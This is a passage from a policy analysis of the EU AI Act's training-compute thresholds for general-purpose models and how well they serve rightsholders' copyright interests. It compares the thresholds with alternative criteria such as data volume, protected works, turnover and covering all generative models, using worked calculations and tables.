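Erben and colleagues would exclude inference compute after release from thresholds for model developers, because they expect downstream companies to use the techniques that require it. This reason is weak when the developer also runs the chatbot and decides how long the model works on each question. It is stronger when others download and run the model, since the developer cannot know how much compute they will use.

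*Statement of the Consultation for the Commission Guidelines* (2025), by the German non-profit information institute FIZ Karlsruhe, adds two more techniques that leave training compute unchanged. One is retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the user's question. The other is to put a few worked examples in the question. Both can make a modest model much more useful. But retrieval is part of the system around the model, and the Act regulates systems separately, so retrieval is a weaker objection to a test for models than distillation is.

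FIZ Karlsruhe also expects providers to optimise their models to stay below the lower threshold. That is plausible for a company already close to the threshold, but the institute gave no example of one that had done so. The incentive at 10^23 FLOP is also modest, because the company would mainly avoid having to provide documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content.

### What outsiders can find out

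The AI Office asked in its 2025 consultation whether compute was the best available metric for generality and capability. FIZ Karlsruhe answered no, partly for a practical reason. In a sample of models, the institute could usually find the number of parameters (P), because developers advertise it. The number of training tokens (D) was harder to find, even for the top model on a popular public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Without D, nobody outside the company can use the formula 6 × P × D to estimate training compute.

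The provider has both numbers, or can work from its hardware records, so the objection is weak against a test that providers apply to their own models. The AI Office can also demand the figures. Outsiders have no such power, so a publisher that suspects a company owes a training-content summary will often be unable to tell whether the model is above 10^23 FLOP.

FIZ Karlsruhe's own example shows how unreliable outside estimates can be. The institute suggested that OpenAI's o4-mini, a capable model, might escape the definition because it was "said to have" around eight billion parameters. OpenAI has not published the figure, so this is a guess. Even if it is right, the example fails because a model of that size can still pass the threshold if it is trained on enough data. It would reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold then under discussion, after about 210 billion tokens, or 400 billion by the institute's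 own calculation. It would reach the final threshold of 10^23 after about 2.1 trillion. Training it on 15 trillion tokens, the figure Caputo gives for leading models, would take 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

### How many models are above each line

The most widely used counts come from Epoch AI, which has to estimate many of the figures itself. To find models above 10^25 FLOP, its researchers looked for models that scored at least as well on tests as the weakest models known to exceed it, including the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. They also searched Chinese leaderboards. They then estimated each candidate's training compute, often with little information from the developer. This search could miss a model that used a great deal of compute but performed badly, so the resulting list is not good evidence that compute and capability are correlated.

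Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP in Epoch AI's database as of the end of December 2024. The Stack reported that Epoch AI had counted more than 200 models above the lower threshold by July 2025.

Forecasts of how many models will exceed the upper threshold vary widely. Erben and colleagues projected the cumulative number of models above 10^25 FLOP for August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Their confidence intervals across the three dates run from 25 to 2,007 models, which is too wide a range for planning. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed the threshold in the following months. Epoch AI concluded from its own forecasts that regulators who use a compute threshold will have to either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

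None of these is a count of models with legal duties, partly because the Commission treats all versions from one pre-training run as a single model. FIZ Karlsruhe thought nobody could reliably estimate how many models the lower threshold would cover, since people can easily fine-tune open models and a single entry on Hugging Face can represent many variants.

The number of models matters because the Commission has few people to examine them. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). With 20 models, the unit would have nearly two people for each, and with 200 it would have more than five models per person. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their own models, so the Commission does not have to test every model itself, but it does have to read what providers send and decide whether to believe it.

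### The dispute over raising 10^25

France asked the Commission for a new threshold before the duties had begun to apply. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) report in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* that France made the request in a government paper of 20 January 2025 and wanted the update by 2 August of that year. The paper was France's contribution to a wider plan for simplifying EU rules, and in it France also called for more support for European AI start-ups.

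By July 2025, Germany was also pushing for a higher threshold. Bertuzzi reported that the two governments wanted to lighten the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has often warned about AI's dangers, also supported revising the threshold, along with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. Article 52(2) already lets providers contest it, so supporters of such a mechanism probably want one that is easier to use. The Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its broader reform of digital rules.

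In a study that the Commission's Joint Research Centre released in October 2025, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because the existing one would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They argued that compute thresholds work best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They suggested reviewing the threshold every six months, and also considered tying it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. A threshold set this way would adjust automatically, but companies would find it harder to plan around, and a leading laboratory might time its disclosures to change it.

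The Commission has not acted on the advice, although LexisNexis reported that it had planned a review for 2026. In April, Bertuzzi called the compute threshold outdated because it reflected technology from two and a half years earlier. The Digital Omnibus did not change the threshold either. The AI Office's scientific panel met on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control as topics of discussion, but not the compute threshold.

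The Act's definition favours a higher threshold, since by late 2026 many models above 10^25 FLOP were several generations behind the most advanced ones. A higher threshold would also let the Commission's small staff concentrate on fewer models. But Article 55 duties would no longer apply to models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, including any highly capable ones built with relatively little compute by the methods that Pistillo and Villalobos describe. The copyright duties would not change.

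Erben and colleagues argue that the threshold does not have to catch every dangerous model, because the Commission can designate models that it misses. They give the same answer to Hooker's point about small models. Hooker also complained that training compute ignores data quality and optimisation, and that fixed figures soon go out of date. Erben and colleagues reply to both complaints that the authorities can adjust the threshold. The Commission does not appear to have used either power so far.

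## Why rightsholders say compute should not be the only test

Rightsholders have attacked the Commission's rules for general-purpose models since 2025, but their published statements contain very little about compute and focus on the copyright chapter of the Code of Practice and the template for the training-content summary. The case against compute as the only test starts from the purpose of the copyright duties, which rightsholders do argue about at length. Its later steps follow from the Commission's own formula and examples, but rightsholders do not spell them out in their statements.

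### What rightsholders have published

The European Writers' Council's *A betrayal of the EU AI Act's objectives* (2025) sets out rightsholders' common position. The 40 organisations that issued this joint statement on 30 July included the main international bodies for record companies, authors' societies, book publishers, journalists, actors and musicians.

The signatories said they were dissatisfied with the Code of Practice, the Guidelines and the template. They rejected the Code because they thought it did not strike a fair balance, and the template because they did not expect it to provide enough transparency. They named the Guidelines once and did not explain what was wrong with them. They also did not mention FLOP or the definition of a general-purpose model, although the Commission had published its tenfold higher threshold twelve days earlier.

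Papers by individual organisations also focus on the Code of Practice and the template. The European Writers' Council's *EWC’S Position on the GPAI Code of Practice and the Template* (2025) objects that providers do not have to list titles, and that the final Code dropped a duty to check the legality of datasets obtained from others. News Media Europe's *Digital Fitness check* (2026) calls the template "alarmingly superficial". An advocate for creators told Euronews (2025) that the Code, the template and the Guidelines "don't provide us any capacity to improve our situation", without singling out compute. The *AI Act implementation package* from STM, the academic publishers' association, comes a little closer to the issue of compute. It lists the Guidelines among the documents that "lack ambition" and mentions an analysis for members, which may discuss scope.

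*Creative & cultural sectors signal profound concerns* (2025) criticises the disclosure thresholds in the draft template, not the compute threshold. Creativity Works!, a coalition of film, television, publishing, music and sports bodies, issued it in May 2025, while the AI Office's consultation was open. Under the draft, providers would have disclosed only the top 10% of internet domains and the datasets that made up more than 5% of the training data. The coalition called these thresholds "arbitrary and easily bypassed". It feared that providers would split their data into smaller sets, and that small rightsholders would never learn whether a company had used their works.

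Splitting would do little to help a company stay under the compute threshold, since the Commission treats everything developed from one pre-training run as one model. The coalition's point about small rightsholders does apply here, because a cut-off by model size also denies information to people whose works were used to train smaller models.

Only Initiative Urheberrecht, an alliance representing about 140,000 German authors and performers, has asked to go beyond the Act's class of models. In its comments on Germany's bill to implement the Act, it asked for annual reports on how well providers of general-purpose systems "and other relevant AI models" meet their transparency duties. It did not say which other models it considered relevant. Creatives Unite's *New EU AI Rules* (2025), an article on a website for the cultural sector, describes the 10^23 criterion and refers readers to a separate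 piece on the limits of FLOP as a metric. The rightsholders' objections that the article reports are not about compute.

The explicit objections came from others. FIZ Karlsruhe, the research-information institute, told the AI Office that training compute as the "(sole) base" of the definition "should not be used". BSA (2025), the software industry's lobby group, warned that a rigid compute threshold would create legal uncertainty and could misidentify which companies the law covers. BSA represents makers of business software, so it was probably worried that the law would cover some of them by mistake, whereas a publisher worries that the law will miss companies it should cover.

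Two things help explain the rightsholders' silence on the threshold. Open Future's *Squaring the Copyright and AI Circle*, an analysis of responses to a call for evidence on EU copyright law, identifies the main dispute as Article 4 of the copyright directive, the exception that lets companies mine works unless the rightsholder has objected. Rightsholders have also directed much of their anger at the largest developers. OpenAI, which the German collecting society GEMA has sued, has models so far above 10^23 FLOP that the lower threshold makes no difference to it. The threshold matters for smaller and more specialised developers. Apart from companies that generate music, these have attracted less attention.

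### Whether a company used protected works

The rightsholders' joint statement quotes the Act's explanation that the copyright duties should help copyright holders to "exercise and enforce their rights". GEMA's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2026), a submission to the German parliament, reports that AI companies mostly neither ask for permission nor tell rightsholders that they have used their works, so a rightsholder has to investigate every company separately, which is slow and expensive. A French report on the summary, published by the government's information site Vie publique, also ties the summary to the aim of helping rightsholders enforce their rights and argues that its legal reach should be proportionate to that aim.

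If that is the purpose, the test for who must publish a summary ought to have some connection with whether a company used protected works, but compute has almost none. According to the law firm Reed Smith's note *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026), GEMA began offering AI developers a licensed set of about 178,000 sound files in July 2026. Suppose one company trains a music model on that set, and another trains a model of the same size, with the same amount of compute, on recordings it copied without permission. The two models may be equally good, and a composer could not tell from their compute or quality which company had used songs without paying.

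A model's output sometimes shows that its developer copied a particular work. GEMA points to a January 2026 study in which researchers at Stanford and Yale got commercial language models to reproduce passages from books. This works only for text that a model has memorised, so a novelist whose book does not come out of a chatbot cannot tell from that whether the company copied it.

The obvious reply is that the legislature imposed these duties only on providers of general-purpose models, which Article 3(63) defines by their generality, and not on every company that uses protected works. The Commission therefore had to look for a sign of generality. The fact that two of the four duties in Article 53(1) serve copyright holders did not allow it to replace that definition, especially as the other two apply to the same models for different reasons. The Parliament and the Council could have required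 a summary of training content from the provider of every generative model, but they did not.

This defence of the Guidelines is convincing, but it does not settle whether the legislature chose the right class of models. The European Commission notes in the introduction to its Guidelines that general-purpose models often learn from vast amounts of text, images and video, which may include protected works. On this reasoning, generality is a rough sign that a company has collected a great deal of other people's work.

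The range of things a language model can do is a fairly good sign of how much copyrighted work it was trained on. A chatbot that can discuss almost any subject must have learned from an enormous range of writing, much of it recent enough to be under copyright. Range is a poor guide for models with narrow output, because a company may need a huge number of recordings to train a model that only makes songs.

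### The same books, different duties

A rightsholder might accept that the duties depend on generality and still object to how the European Commission tests for it. The Commission considers it an advantage that compute combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples in a single figure. For copyright purposes this is a drawback, because only the training examples involve anyone's works.

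The formula for language models, 6 × P × D, makes the effect easy to calculate. Setting the result at 10^23 and solving for D gives the number of training tokens at which a model of a given size reaches the threshold. For a model with 70 billion parameters:

10^23 ÷ (6 × 70 billion) ≈ 240 billion tokens

The table gives the same calculation for other sizes, with the tokens also expressed as books of 100,000 tokens each.

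| Parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^23 FLOP | Equivalent in books |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 28 trillion | 280 million |
| 1 billion | 17 trillion | 170 million |
| 8 billion | 2.1 trillion | 21 million |
| 70 billion | 240 billion | 2.4 million |
| 400 billion | 42 billion | 420,000 |

A company with a 70-billion-parameter model reaches the threshold after training on the equivalent of 2.4 million books, while one with a one-billion-parameter model can use 70 times as much text before reaching it. If both companies copy the same ten million books, or about a trillion tokens, to train their models, the one with the larger model uses 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP and has to publish a summary. The other uses 6 × 10^21 FLOP, about 6% of the threshold, and normally does not have to.

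Two of the Commission's own reference models show the effect. Model A, with 3.8 billion parameters, learned from 3.3 trillion tokens and is below the threshold. Model G, with 2.6 billion parameters, is above it, although its developer had only 61 billion tokens of text and used them 164 times. Unless Model A's developer also repeated its text dozens of times, Model A learned from far more writing than Model G. An author is more likely to have had a book in Model A's training data, and would get a summary only from the provider of Model G. (Both are examples of how to calculate compute, so this assumes that companies supply them in the EU and that no exception applies.)

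The connection between compute and data is even weaker for image generators. For Model B, the Commission multiplied chip hours by the chips' speed, so the calculation does not include the number of pictures. A photographer could know a generator's exact compute and still not know whether it was trained on a million photographs or a billion.

The best evidence against this argument is Model C, which is also on the Commission's list. It has only 600 million parameters but reaches 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP on 36 trillion tokens, so a small model can exceed the threshold if its developer trains it on enough text. The Commission's survey suggests that many commercial developers of small models now do this, since six of the seven language models on its list are above the threshold. The gap is probably narrower in practice than the table suggests, and it should shrink further if developers keep adding data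 to small models and the Commission does not change the threshold.

Under paragraph 20, a small model can still count as a general-purpose model by exception, and there would be a reasonable case for including Model A, which fits the wording of recital 98. But the exception depends on what the model can do, not on what its developer copied, and the developer makes the first judgement. A developer that does not want to publish a summary has little reason to conclude that its own model is exceptional.

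Rightsholders' objection that compute does not measure the use of protected works also applies, to a lesser degree, to token counts. Trillions of tokens may consist largely of computer code, public records and text generated by another model, while a much smaller number may consist entirely of new novels. A company that trains an existing model further on 10,000 books uses about a billion tokens, far too few to reach any plausible threshold based on volume. The token comparison is good evidence that a compute threshold treats similar users of text differently, but it does not show that a token threshold would treat them correctly.

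### The music generator

The Guidelines include an example that directly concerns songwriters and performers, a model trained specifically to generate music from text prompts that include lyrics. The Commission reasons that the model meets both conditions of the criterion, because its training used 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold, and it can generate speech by singing the lyrics. But the Commission concludes that it is not a general-purpose model if it can competently perform only this narrow set of tasks.

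This brings to mind Suno and Udio, whose services turn a written description into a finished song. Music Business Worldwide's *The EU AI Act's rules on AI content labeling and training* (2026) explains that, as providers of generative systems, they have to mark their output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The duties to have a copyright policy and publish the summary apply instead to makers of general-purpose models. If a commercial music generator matches the Commission's example, the Act will not help songwriters find out whose songs the company used to build it, although listeners will be able to find out that a song was made by a machine.

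This is a sizeable exception. GEMA reported in February 2026 that about 39% of the tracks uploaded to the streaming service Deezer were fully AI-generated, and Music Business Worldwide reported that the share passed half of new uploads in June, at nearly 90,000 tracks a day. These figures are for uploads, not plays, so they overstate the AI-generated share of the music people hear. GEMA also cites forecasts that musicians will lose 24% to 27% of their income to generative AI, but it and its French counterpart commissioned one of the studies.

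Voice actors are in a similar position. The Commission also excludes a model trained with 10^24 FLOP specifically to turn text into speech, although its developer needs recordings of people speaking.

The music generator falls outside the rules for general-purpose models because the Commission considers the range of tasks a model can perform as well as its training compute. On compute and type of output alone, the model would be covered, and its provider would owe composers a summary of its training content. In this example, rightsholders would do better if the 10^23 criterion were applied mechanically. They really object to the requirement of generality, which comes from Article 3(63).

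Rightsholders have an argument based on the definition of a general-purpose model, though it comes from the European Commission's reasoning about image generators and not from any rightsholder's paper. The Commission lets image generators count as general-purpose because their output is so varied. A good music generator's output is also varied, from advertising jingles and film scores to lullabies and backing tracks for guitar practice, so it is not obvious why it should count as narrow.

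Recital 99 lists audio alongside images and video as a form of flexible content, but the Commission treats music generators differently from image generators and gives no reason. As things stand, an illustrator can expect a summary of the training data from the maker of a large image generator, while a composer cannot expect one from the maker of a music generator trained with the same compute.

The Commission's wording leaves some room to treat a music generator as a general-purpose model, because the exclusion applies only "if" the model has a narrow set of tasks. A commercial generator that also writes its own lyrics, imitates voices, edits recordings and produces spoken audio would be harder to call narrow than the one in the Commission's example. The AI Office could decide in a particular case that such a generator is not narrow, without changing the Guidelines. The provider would reply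 that all of this is still making music, and the Commission's example would give it a fair chance of winning.

### What copyright law does without the Act

When creators complained in 2025, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Euronews that the Act "in no way affects existing EU copyright laws". A company outside Chapter V can still be sued for copyright infringement. A year later, a German court showed in a case about a music generator that this legal risk is real.

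On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court I largely upheld GEMA's claims against Suno over six well-known compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Reed Smith reports that the court held that Suno infringed copyright by copying the works for training in the United States, storing them in its model on German servers, and generating songs in which listeners could still recognise them. The exception for text and data mining did not cover the copies in the model. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* (2026) adds that the court ordered Suno to stop using the six works for training and to stop offering that model in Germany.

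Reed Smith's account does not suggest that the result depended on whether Suno's model is general-purpose. The judges did discuss Article 53, and explained orally that a provider can meet both copyright duties and still be liable for infringement. They also relied on recital 107 for the view that the Act should make enforcement easier for rightsholders. So the ruling supports both the reply that copyright law binds everyone and the rightsholders' account of what the duties are for.

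The way GEMA won is less encouraging for other rightsholders. Suno did not dispute that the six works were in its training data, or that it had bypassed a technical protection to take recordings from YouTube. GEMA could also show that the model reproduced the works when prompted with the lyrics, the title and a style, although it sometimes entered the prompts more than 100 times. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* (2026) describes the ruling as one about models that reproduce works on relatively simple prompts.

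A composer of obscure songs has no such evidence if a model has absorbed her style but cannot repeat any of her tunes. A summary of the training data would help her more than it would help GEMA, but not very much if it followed the present template. Had Suno published one, it would presumably have named YouTube as a source without identifying which recordings the company took.

The law is also unsettled. The judgment is not final, and GEMA's earlier victory over OpenAI is under appeal. The Munich court could hear the claims about training in the United States only because of a German statute on collecting societies, and record labels and music publishers cannot use that statute. In December 2025 the Hamburg Court of Appeals held that creating a training dataset may fall within the mining exceptions, and it took a strict view of when a reservation counts as machine-readable. Copyright law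 still applies, but a right to sue is of little use to rightsholders who cannot find out whether a company used their work.

### Who can do the count

The compute test is also hard for outsiders to apply, because they can seldom learn how many tokens a company used in training. Suppose a small company advertises a chatbot with eight billion parameters. To find out whether the company owes a summary of its training data, a publisher must first learn how many tokens the company used, but it wanted the summary to learn about that data.

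FIZ Karlsruhe tried counting training compute from the outside, as a rightsholder would, and concluded that the method was ineffective, took far too long compared with other approaches and would leave a gap in enforcement.

Outsiders can observe a model's generality more easily than its training compute. Anyone with access to an eight-billion-parameter chatbot can test how well it summarises a contract, translates a poem, plans a lesson and corrects code. The results would be rough, and a publisher and a provider would disagree about what counts as competent, but the publisher could at least submit them to the AI Office as evidence. When the Commission moved from the Act's definition to a compute figure, it made it easier for providers to tell whether a model counts as general-purpose, but in effect left everyone else unable to check.

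The AI Office can request the figures and re-examine them, and according to Music Business Worldwide it can now also open cases in response to complaints. Rightsholders can write to the Office, but without a formal right to complain they cannot insist on an answer. Initiative Urheberrecht raised a similar objection to the German bill, which provides a complaints office mainly for consumers and nothing specific for authors.

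Secrecy would remain if the Commission replaced compute with a test based on data because, as with compute, only the provider knows what data it used. Secrecy is the weakest argument for a different criterion. It supports more disclosure instead, for instance by companies that decide their models fall outside the definition.

The Commission's strongest practical argument is that small developers need a test they can carry out themselves, and calculating compute by multiplication costs less than a legal opinion. The financial-markets association AFME also supported compute when the AI Office asked whether it was the best available metric for deciding when a modification of a model is large enough to matter, though AFME wanted narrow, specialised models excluded regardless of the figure. A test based on whether the training data included protected works would take far more effort and would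 catch nearly everyone, since almost any collection of recent text from the web contains some.

That argument is weaker for copyright than for the other duties. A company that mines works commercially must already ensure that it has lawful access to them and that their owners have not reserved their rights. It should therefore know roughly where its data came from, however much compute it uses. Recording this on a template adds some work, but hardly enough that small firms need a compute threshold to spare them from it.

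## Criteria proposed for the copyright duties

Hardly anyone has proposed a direct replacement for the 10^23 FLOP test. Most of the alternatives come from related disputes over disclosure, payment and proof in court, where legislators and lobbyists had to decide which AI companies a rule should cover. Some of their criteria would suit the duties to have a copyright policy and publish a training-content summary, but others would need a lot of adapting.

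### The Parliament's rule for generative models

The oldest of these ideas is a separate rule for generative models, which produce text, images, music or video. In 2023 the European Parliament added Article 28b to its version of the AI Act, with duties for what it called foundation models, meaning broad models that companies can adapt to many tasks. Paragraph 4, which did not mention compute, would have required providers of generative AI, and companies that specialised a foundation model into a generative system, to disclose their use of copyrighted works for training.

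Eleven German organisations, including book publishers, record companies and the professional football league, backed the rule in a letter to the economy ministry, SPIO's *Stellungnahme zu den im Rahmen des AI Act diskutierten Transparenzregelungen* (2023). SPIO is the German film industry's umbrella body. The organisations wanted the rule sharpened so that rightsholders could identify every protected work in the training data. A month later, in SPIO's *Positionierung zu den im Rahmen des AI Act diskutierten Transparenzregelungen* (2023), they also called for a duty to document those works. They opposed a plan, reportedly agreed by Germany, France and Italy, to rely on codes of conduct.

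The final Act has no separate rule for generative models. It requires a summary of all training content, protected or not, but only for general-purpose models. A music generator built from scratch might also have escaped Article 28b of the Parliament's draft, because the Parliament's definition of foundation models required breadth too. But Article 28b would have covered a company that turned an existing chatbot into a novel-writing program, however little compute it used.

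In March 2026, the European Parliament adopted *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a non-binding resolution, by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. The resolution calls for "any provider or deployer" of generative models and systems to list each protected work used in training. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work.

### The volume of training data

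A volume test would count the text, pictures or recordings that a company trained on and apply the duties above a set amount. No rightsholders' organisation appears to have asked for such a test. It would address part of their objection to using compute as the criterion, because a token count does not depend on the size of the model.

Microsoft made the main objection in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned 2025 paper that answers the AI Office's question about whether compute is the best metric for generality and capability. The attribution is based on the German parliament's lobbying register. Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to the economy ministry on 23 June 2025.

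Microsoft would rather test capabilities directly, but among simple quantities it prefers compute to data. It argues that "data quality, not volume, is what drives model risk or performance", and that methods for measuring the amount of data have more gaps than those for compute. Providers also have to track compute for other purposes, such as working out energy consumption. Microsoft considers the money invested in training a worse indicator than either compute or data.

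The point about quality fairly answers the AI Office's question, but it has little bearing on copyright. A publisher wants to know whether a company copied its books, even if the books did not improve the model.

A threshold based on tokens would also be hard to measure. A developer that trains on the same text repeatedly, as one in the Commission's examples did 164 times, could report either the number of distinct tokens or the much larger total. The number of distinct tokens is the right figure for copyright purposes, but a regulator would have to specify that. Developers also divide text into tokens in different ways, and images and audio would need their own units and thresholds.

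A volume test would add almost no work for a small developer of language models, which needs the token count for the Commission's compute formula anyway. As with compute, only the AI Office could check the figure. A company could keep its count low by starting from a published model and training it only on material it lacks. If the test excluded synthetic text, the company could also replace some of its human writing with another model's output.

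The bigger weakness of a volume threshold is that it would exempt many of the companies that do specialised training on small datasets. Katharina de la Durantaye, a law professor in Berlin, told the German parliament's culture committee in *Stellungnahme für das öffentliche Fachgespräch des Ausschusses für Kultur und Medien* (2026) that each item in a dataset becomes more valuable, and harder to replace, as the dataset gets smaller. De la Durantaye therefore thinks that rightsholders can earn more per work from specialised training than from the training of large base models. With a volume threshold, the rightsholders who could earn the most per work would get the least information about the use of their works.

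### The kind of data

A test based on the kind of data could depend on whether the company used scraped material, which automated programs called crawlers copy from websites, or on whether it used protected works, the criterion in the former Article 28b(4). No one appears to support scraping as the boundary for the duties, but the European Commission already asks about it. According to its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the training-content summary should name the provider's crawlers, give the period of collection and describe what they collected.

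A scraping test would be easy to apply, because a company knows whether it has run a crawler. Website operators could partly verify a company's answer from their server records if crawlers identified themselves, as the Parliament wants them to.

A scraping test would also be easy to get round. A company can download a dataset that somebody else scraped, or buy books and scan them. News Media Europe's *Contribution to the Call for Evidence on a targeted initiative* (2026) describes another gap. A developer can collect paywalled newspaper articles from illegal websites that copy them, without visiting the newspaper's own site. The test would have to cover material that anyone scraped, and even then it would miss the scanned books.

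A test for protected works would not have these gaps, but it is harder to apply to individual works. Copyright arises without registration, so there is no complete list to check against. *Key Issues* (2026), from the open-licensing non-profit Creative Commons, lists the difficulty of determining copyright status among the problems with today's opt-out.

If a single protected work were enough to trigger the duties, a developer would not need to check every work. Almost any collection of recent web text contains protected works, so the test would mainly exempt companies that use only their own material or works out of copyright. Legislators would have to decide whether to also exempt companies that have a licence for every protected work they use. There would be a good case for doing so, since the rightsholders would already know about the use.

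A register of rights reservations may make checking easier. The Commission is finishing a study on one that would identify works by digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from the content. A developer could compare its collection with the register before training, and an auditor could do so afterwards. The register would contain only works that somebody had entered, so small authors would still depend on the developer's own records.

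### Output that competes with the works

Authors and musicians fear that AI will replace their work as well as copy it. A test based on that fear would be whether a model's output competes with the works its developer used. Nobody appears to have proposed this test for deciding which models need the copyright policy or the summary, but some proposals use it to decide who should pay.

The German government wants providers to pay rightsholders when AI produces text, music or videos that compete with human works, according to UA.News' *Germany proposes compensation for rights holders from AI providers*, citing the German news programme Tagesschau. The Parliament's resolution asks the Commission to look into compensation from providers that "demonstrably divert traffic and revenue" from news outlets.

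De la Durantaye's analysis shows why this works badly as a test for disclosure. Developers copy works during training, but the economic harm mostly comes later, when people use the finished applications. Many of the harmful outputs only resemble an author's style, which copyright does not protect. In de la Durantaye's view, a large base model does not directly replace any human work. Many applications built on one, such as tools for medical diagnosis, do not compete with authors either.

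If the duty to publish a training-data summary depended on competition with the copied works, the developer of a base model could argue that the duty belongs to the company that built the application, which may have copied very little. A textbook publisher whose books were used to train a diagnostic tool would not find out, although it has as much reason to want to know as a novelist does.

Measuring competition by lost sales would require a market study after release, which is too late for a policy that should govern data collection and too expensive for most small firms. A cheaper test would be whether the model produces the same kind of work it learned from, which anyone able to use the model could check. This would settle the question for a music generator but help much less with a chatbot, which can produce some version of almost any kind of text.

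### Commercial scale

Commercial scale is the easiest criterion to apply, and its supporters are again concerned with money. In July 2026 the French member of parliament Céline Calvez proposed a compulsory contribution from AI providers whose turnover in France exceeds a threshold that the government would set by decree. Mondaq's *Droit d’auteur et IA* reports that Arcom, the French media regulator, would calculate the amount, and that a provider could reduce it by showing licence agreements with authors. According to El Periódico's *Francia propone que los operadores de IA paguen una 'tasa por derechos de autor'* (2026), paying the contribution would not give a provider permission to use anyone's works.

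Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, also favours a turnover-based contribution from all providers operating commercially in Europe. De la Durantaye would charge a levy on revenue earned in the country and distribute it through collecting societies. Creative Commons also supports a levy, but for a general fund for open information, with no right to payment for individual rightsholders.

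Tax authorities already collect turnover figures, so a regulator could check them. Firms below the threshold would have nothing to do, so small developers would probably like this criterion best. But turnover from a model comes only after training, so a start-up might copy millions of articles, throw away its records and cross the threshold two years later without the records needed to summarise its training data. The law would therefore have to make every developer keep records from the start, which would bring back some of the cost the threshold was meant to avoid.

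A turnover test would also exempt some free models that the Act now covers, including some that thousands of other companies use. Many developers publish their weights free of charge and earn money from other products, if at all. A corporate group could book that income in another subsidiary.

### No threshold, with lighter duties for small firms

The Parliament's resolution sets no threshold for disclosure. It extends disclosure beyond training to fine-tuning and to the documents a chatbot retrieves while it answers. News Media Europe asks for the same scope. Initiative Urheberrecht, the German authors' alliance, wants companies to obtain permission before they train generative AI on protected works, and to disclose their logs, text collections and model versions (*Leitplanken für generative KI*, 2026).

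None of these proposals sets lighter disclosure duties for small firms, but the Commission's template already does so to a modest extent. A large provider lists the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, while a small or medium-sized one lists the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If each scraped 100,000 domains, the large provider would list 10,000 and the smaller one 1,000. A law could extend the summary to every generative model and keep this relief, an obvious compromise that nobody appears to have proposed.

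The regulator would only have to show that a model generates content and that someone supplies it in the EU. Anyone with access to the model could check this, which is an advantage over a compute threshold.

The burden would depend on the form of disclosure. A company that trained a chatbot further on 10,000 books could describe the collection in a paragraph, and the Parliament's itemised list would be a spreadsheet of 10,000 titles. For a model trained on the web, the itemised list would be far longer. At 1,000 tokens a page, a trillion tokens come from a billion pages, and the developer does not know who owns most of them. A small firm could manage the template far more easily than the list.

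This criterion would be harder to evade than any other. A developer could stay out of the EU or argue that its model does not generate anything new. A large company might have a small subsidiary train its models to qualify for the lighter duties, but the law could prevent this by counting the size of the whole group.

Enforcement is the main difficulty, because the AI Office has a few dozen people working on compliance and would be responsible for every fine-tuned variant of every generative model. The Parliament would like a trusted intermediary, such as the EU's intellectual property office (EUIPO), to receive the information, notify rightsholders and judge whether providers have disclosed enough. Initiative Urheberrecht wants the German patent office to help supervise the transparency duties in Germany.

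### The five models under each criterion

The table applies each criterion to five models, four from the Commission's Guidelines and one that a company has trained further on 10,000 books. Since nobody has proposed a figure for data volume, the table uses a threshold of one trillion distinct tokens, the equivalent of ten million books. The row on protected works assumes that a developer with licences for all of those works would be exempt from the copyright duties.

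| Criterion | Model A (7.5 × 10^22 FLOP) | Music generator prompted with lyrics (10^24 FLOP) | Model further trained on 10,000 books | Language model trained on the web (10^24 FLOP) | Speech transcriber (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present test | Normally no | No, if its tasks are narrow | No | Probably yes | No |
| More than one trillion tokens | Yes (3.3 trillion) | Unclear, needs a unit for audio | No (one billion) | Yes, if it has fewer than about 170 billion parameters | Unclear, needs a unit for audio |
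| Scraped material | Probably yes | Probably yes | Not if the company scanned the books | Yes | Depends on the recordings |
| Protected works without a licence | Almost certainly yes | Yes, unless licensed | Yes, unless licensed or out of copyright | Almost certainly yes | Probably yes |
| Output competes with the works | Partly | Yes | Depends on the books and the use | Partly | Hardly |
| Commercial scale | Depends on turnover | Depends on turnover | Depends on turnover | Depends on turnover | Depends on turnover |
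| Every generative model | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the further training | Yes | Probably not |

The figure of 170 billion parameters comes from the Commission's formula, which gives 10^24 ÷ (6 × 10^12), or about 1.7 × 10^11, parameters for a run of 10^24 FLOP on one trillion tokens. A larger model trained with the same compute would have been trained on less text and would fail the volume test, although the present test would probably cover it.

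A volume criterion helps with Model A but misses the model trained on 10,000 books, which is a poor result if the books are recent novels. The criterion in the last row is hard to apply to the transcriber. The Parliament distinguishes generative AI from systems that mainly classify or predict, and transcribing speech does not create new content in any ordinary sense. The transcriber's developer may nonetheless have copied thousands of hours of broadcasts and audiobooks. Only the protected-works test is likely to cover all five models, because it depends only on copying.

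### Which law would have to change

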